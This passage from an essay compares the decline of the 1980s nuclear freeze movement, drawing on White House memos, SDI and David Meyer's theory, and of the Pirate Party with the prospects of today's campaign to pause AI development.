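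In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue and lost 49 states. The freeze campaign merged with an older peace group in 1987. Their joint organisation, Peace Action, still exists, so the movement left a lasting institution, though probably few politicians have feared it since.

### Why the freeze faded

Reagan's staff had planned for some of this. In the spring of 1982 James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to win over a significant part of the movement. Another official, Red Cavaney, advised against ridiculing people whose beliefs might have moral roots. In a radio address that April, Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them, and said that such a war "cannot be won and must never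 be fought".

In March 1983 he went further and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield that would stop incoming missiles. It offered safety without an agreement with Moscow. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the year before as a reply to the freeze. The United States never built such a shield, but the plan let the president present himself as the person trying to end the nuclear threat, and Maar thinks the campaign could not recover from that. An agreement with Moscow also looked less attractive after September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board.

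The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that movements against nuclear weapons decline when political institutions seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. Simple demands then lose their urgency, and the groups in a coalition have less reason to stay together. He thinks Downs's account of public boredom misses this. Arms talks and calmer speeches made nuclear war seem less imminent, and news coverage fell sharply after 1983. The danger itself is harder to judge, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986.

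The American case can't settle the argument, because concessions and fatigue would both have produced a decline in about 1984. West Germany is a partial counterexample to Meyer. The peace movement there shrank after its main demand failed and the new American missiles arrived, so people may give up because they have lost as well as because they feel reassured.

### Did the freeze influence arms control?

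The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range ones. Wittner regards this as a victory for the freeze and its allies abroad. Part of his evidence is that Reagan told his secretary of state in late 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, also said that his policy had absorbed demands from antiwar organisations.

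The opposite view is that the build-up worked. According to an essay on ZNetwork, George Bush said that the Russians could not keep up, and that if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers" the Cold War would still be going on. Some historians instead credit Reagan's own, apparently sincere, dislike of nuclear weapons. The treaties came after the freeze had faded and Reagan had won re-election easily, so by then he had little to fear from its voters.

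European protest may also deserve some of the credit that Americans give to the freeze. Reagan proposed the basis of the 1987 treaty, no medium-range missiles on either side, in November 1981, a month after the huge demonstration in Bonn and well before the rally in New York. History News Network quotes him as later saying that concern in West Germany and other European countries was one reason for starting talks early. Many observers thought he expected Moscow to refuse the offer. If so, a proposal meant partly to calm protesters became a treaty once a Soviet leader accepted it.

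The White House memos are the best evidence of influence, because officials wrote them at the time and had no reason to flatter the campaign. They show that the freeze helped change what the administration said. It probably also made a return to serious negotiation more likely, but the treaties seem to have depended more on Gorbachev. When Wittner presented his broader case at the Wilson Center, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, broadly agreed but disputed important points.

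### Which causes of decline apply to AI

Politicians could absorb a demand for a pause in AI development much as they absorbed the freeze. Both demands are simple to state, and both depend on rival powers stopping together. A legislature could pass a resolution in favour of a pause "when conditions allow" and approve money for new computing centres a week later. The British Labour Party has already promised binding rules on AI and then delayed them.

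The Strategic Defense Initiative may also have a counterpart in AI safety research. AI companies say this research will let them build more powerful systems without losing control of them. If the public believes them, a pause will seem unnecessary whether or not they are right, and few voters can judge the research any better than Americans in 1983 could judge a missile shield.

Official reassurance could have a similar effect. If Meyer is right, the US government's Super Intelligence Force could reduce support for the campaigners even if it changed nothing in the laboratories. He also finds that anti-nuclear movements have usually grown when experts who were losing arguments inside government turned to the public for help. Jacob Coxon did something like this when he resigned from Anthropic. If companies and governments gave worried researchers more say, fewer of them would go to the press,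 and the campaigners would lose some of their most convincing witnesses.

The danger from AI may be harder to forget than the danger of nuclear war. Most Americans never saw a nuclear missile, and they had little to remind them of the threat once news coverage faded. People use AI every day, and each new model brings more news and possibly another incident. Governments would also struggle to declare the problem solved, because they have no equivalent of the destroyed missiles that inspectors could count after 1987.

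The Pirates' history suggests that this advantage is smaller than it looks. They collapsed even though people kept using the internet every day, it changed enormously after 2009, and the biggest surveillance scandal in its history broke during a German election campaign. Constantly using a technology can remind people of its dangers, but it also reminds them how much they like it.

Streaming subscriptions gave the Pirates' file-sharing supporters most of what they wanted without any change in copyright law. AI companies may likewise give parents the safer chatbots they want, and parts of the AI backlash could fade as a result. But nobody can buy protection from an AI system that has escaped human control, so people who worry about that have less reason to be satisfied with a better product.

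The surge in sign-ups to Pause AI in Britain after Coxon's warning looks a lot like the Pirate Party's surge in Sweden after the Pirate Bay verdict. The Swedish party had at first charged its members five kronor, about 70 American cents at the time, and later made joining free. The next election will show how committed Pause AI's recruits are, but the group could find out sooner by asking them for a small annual fee.
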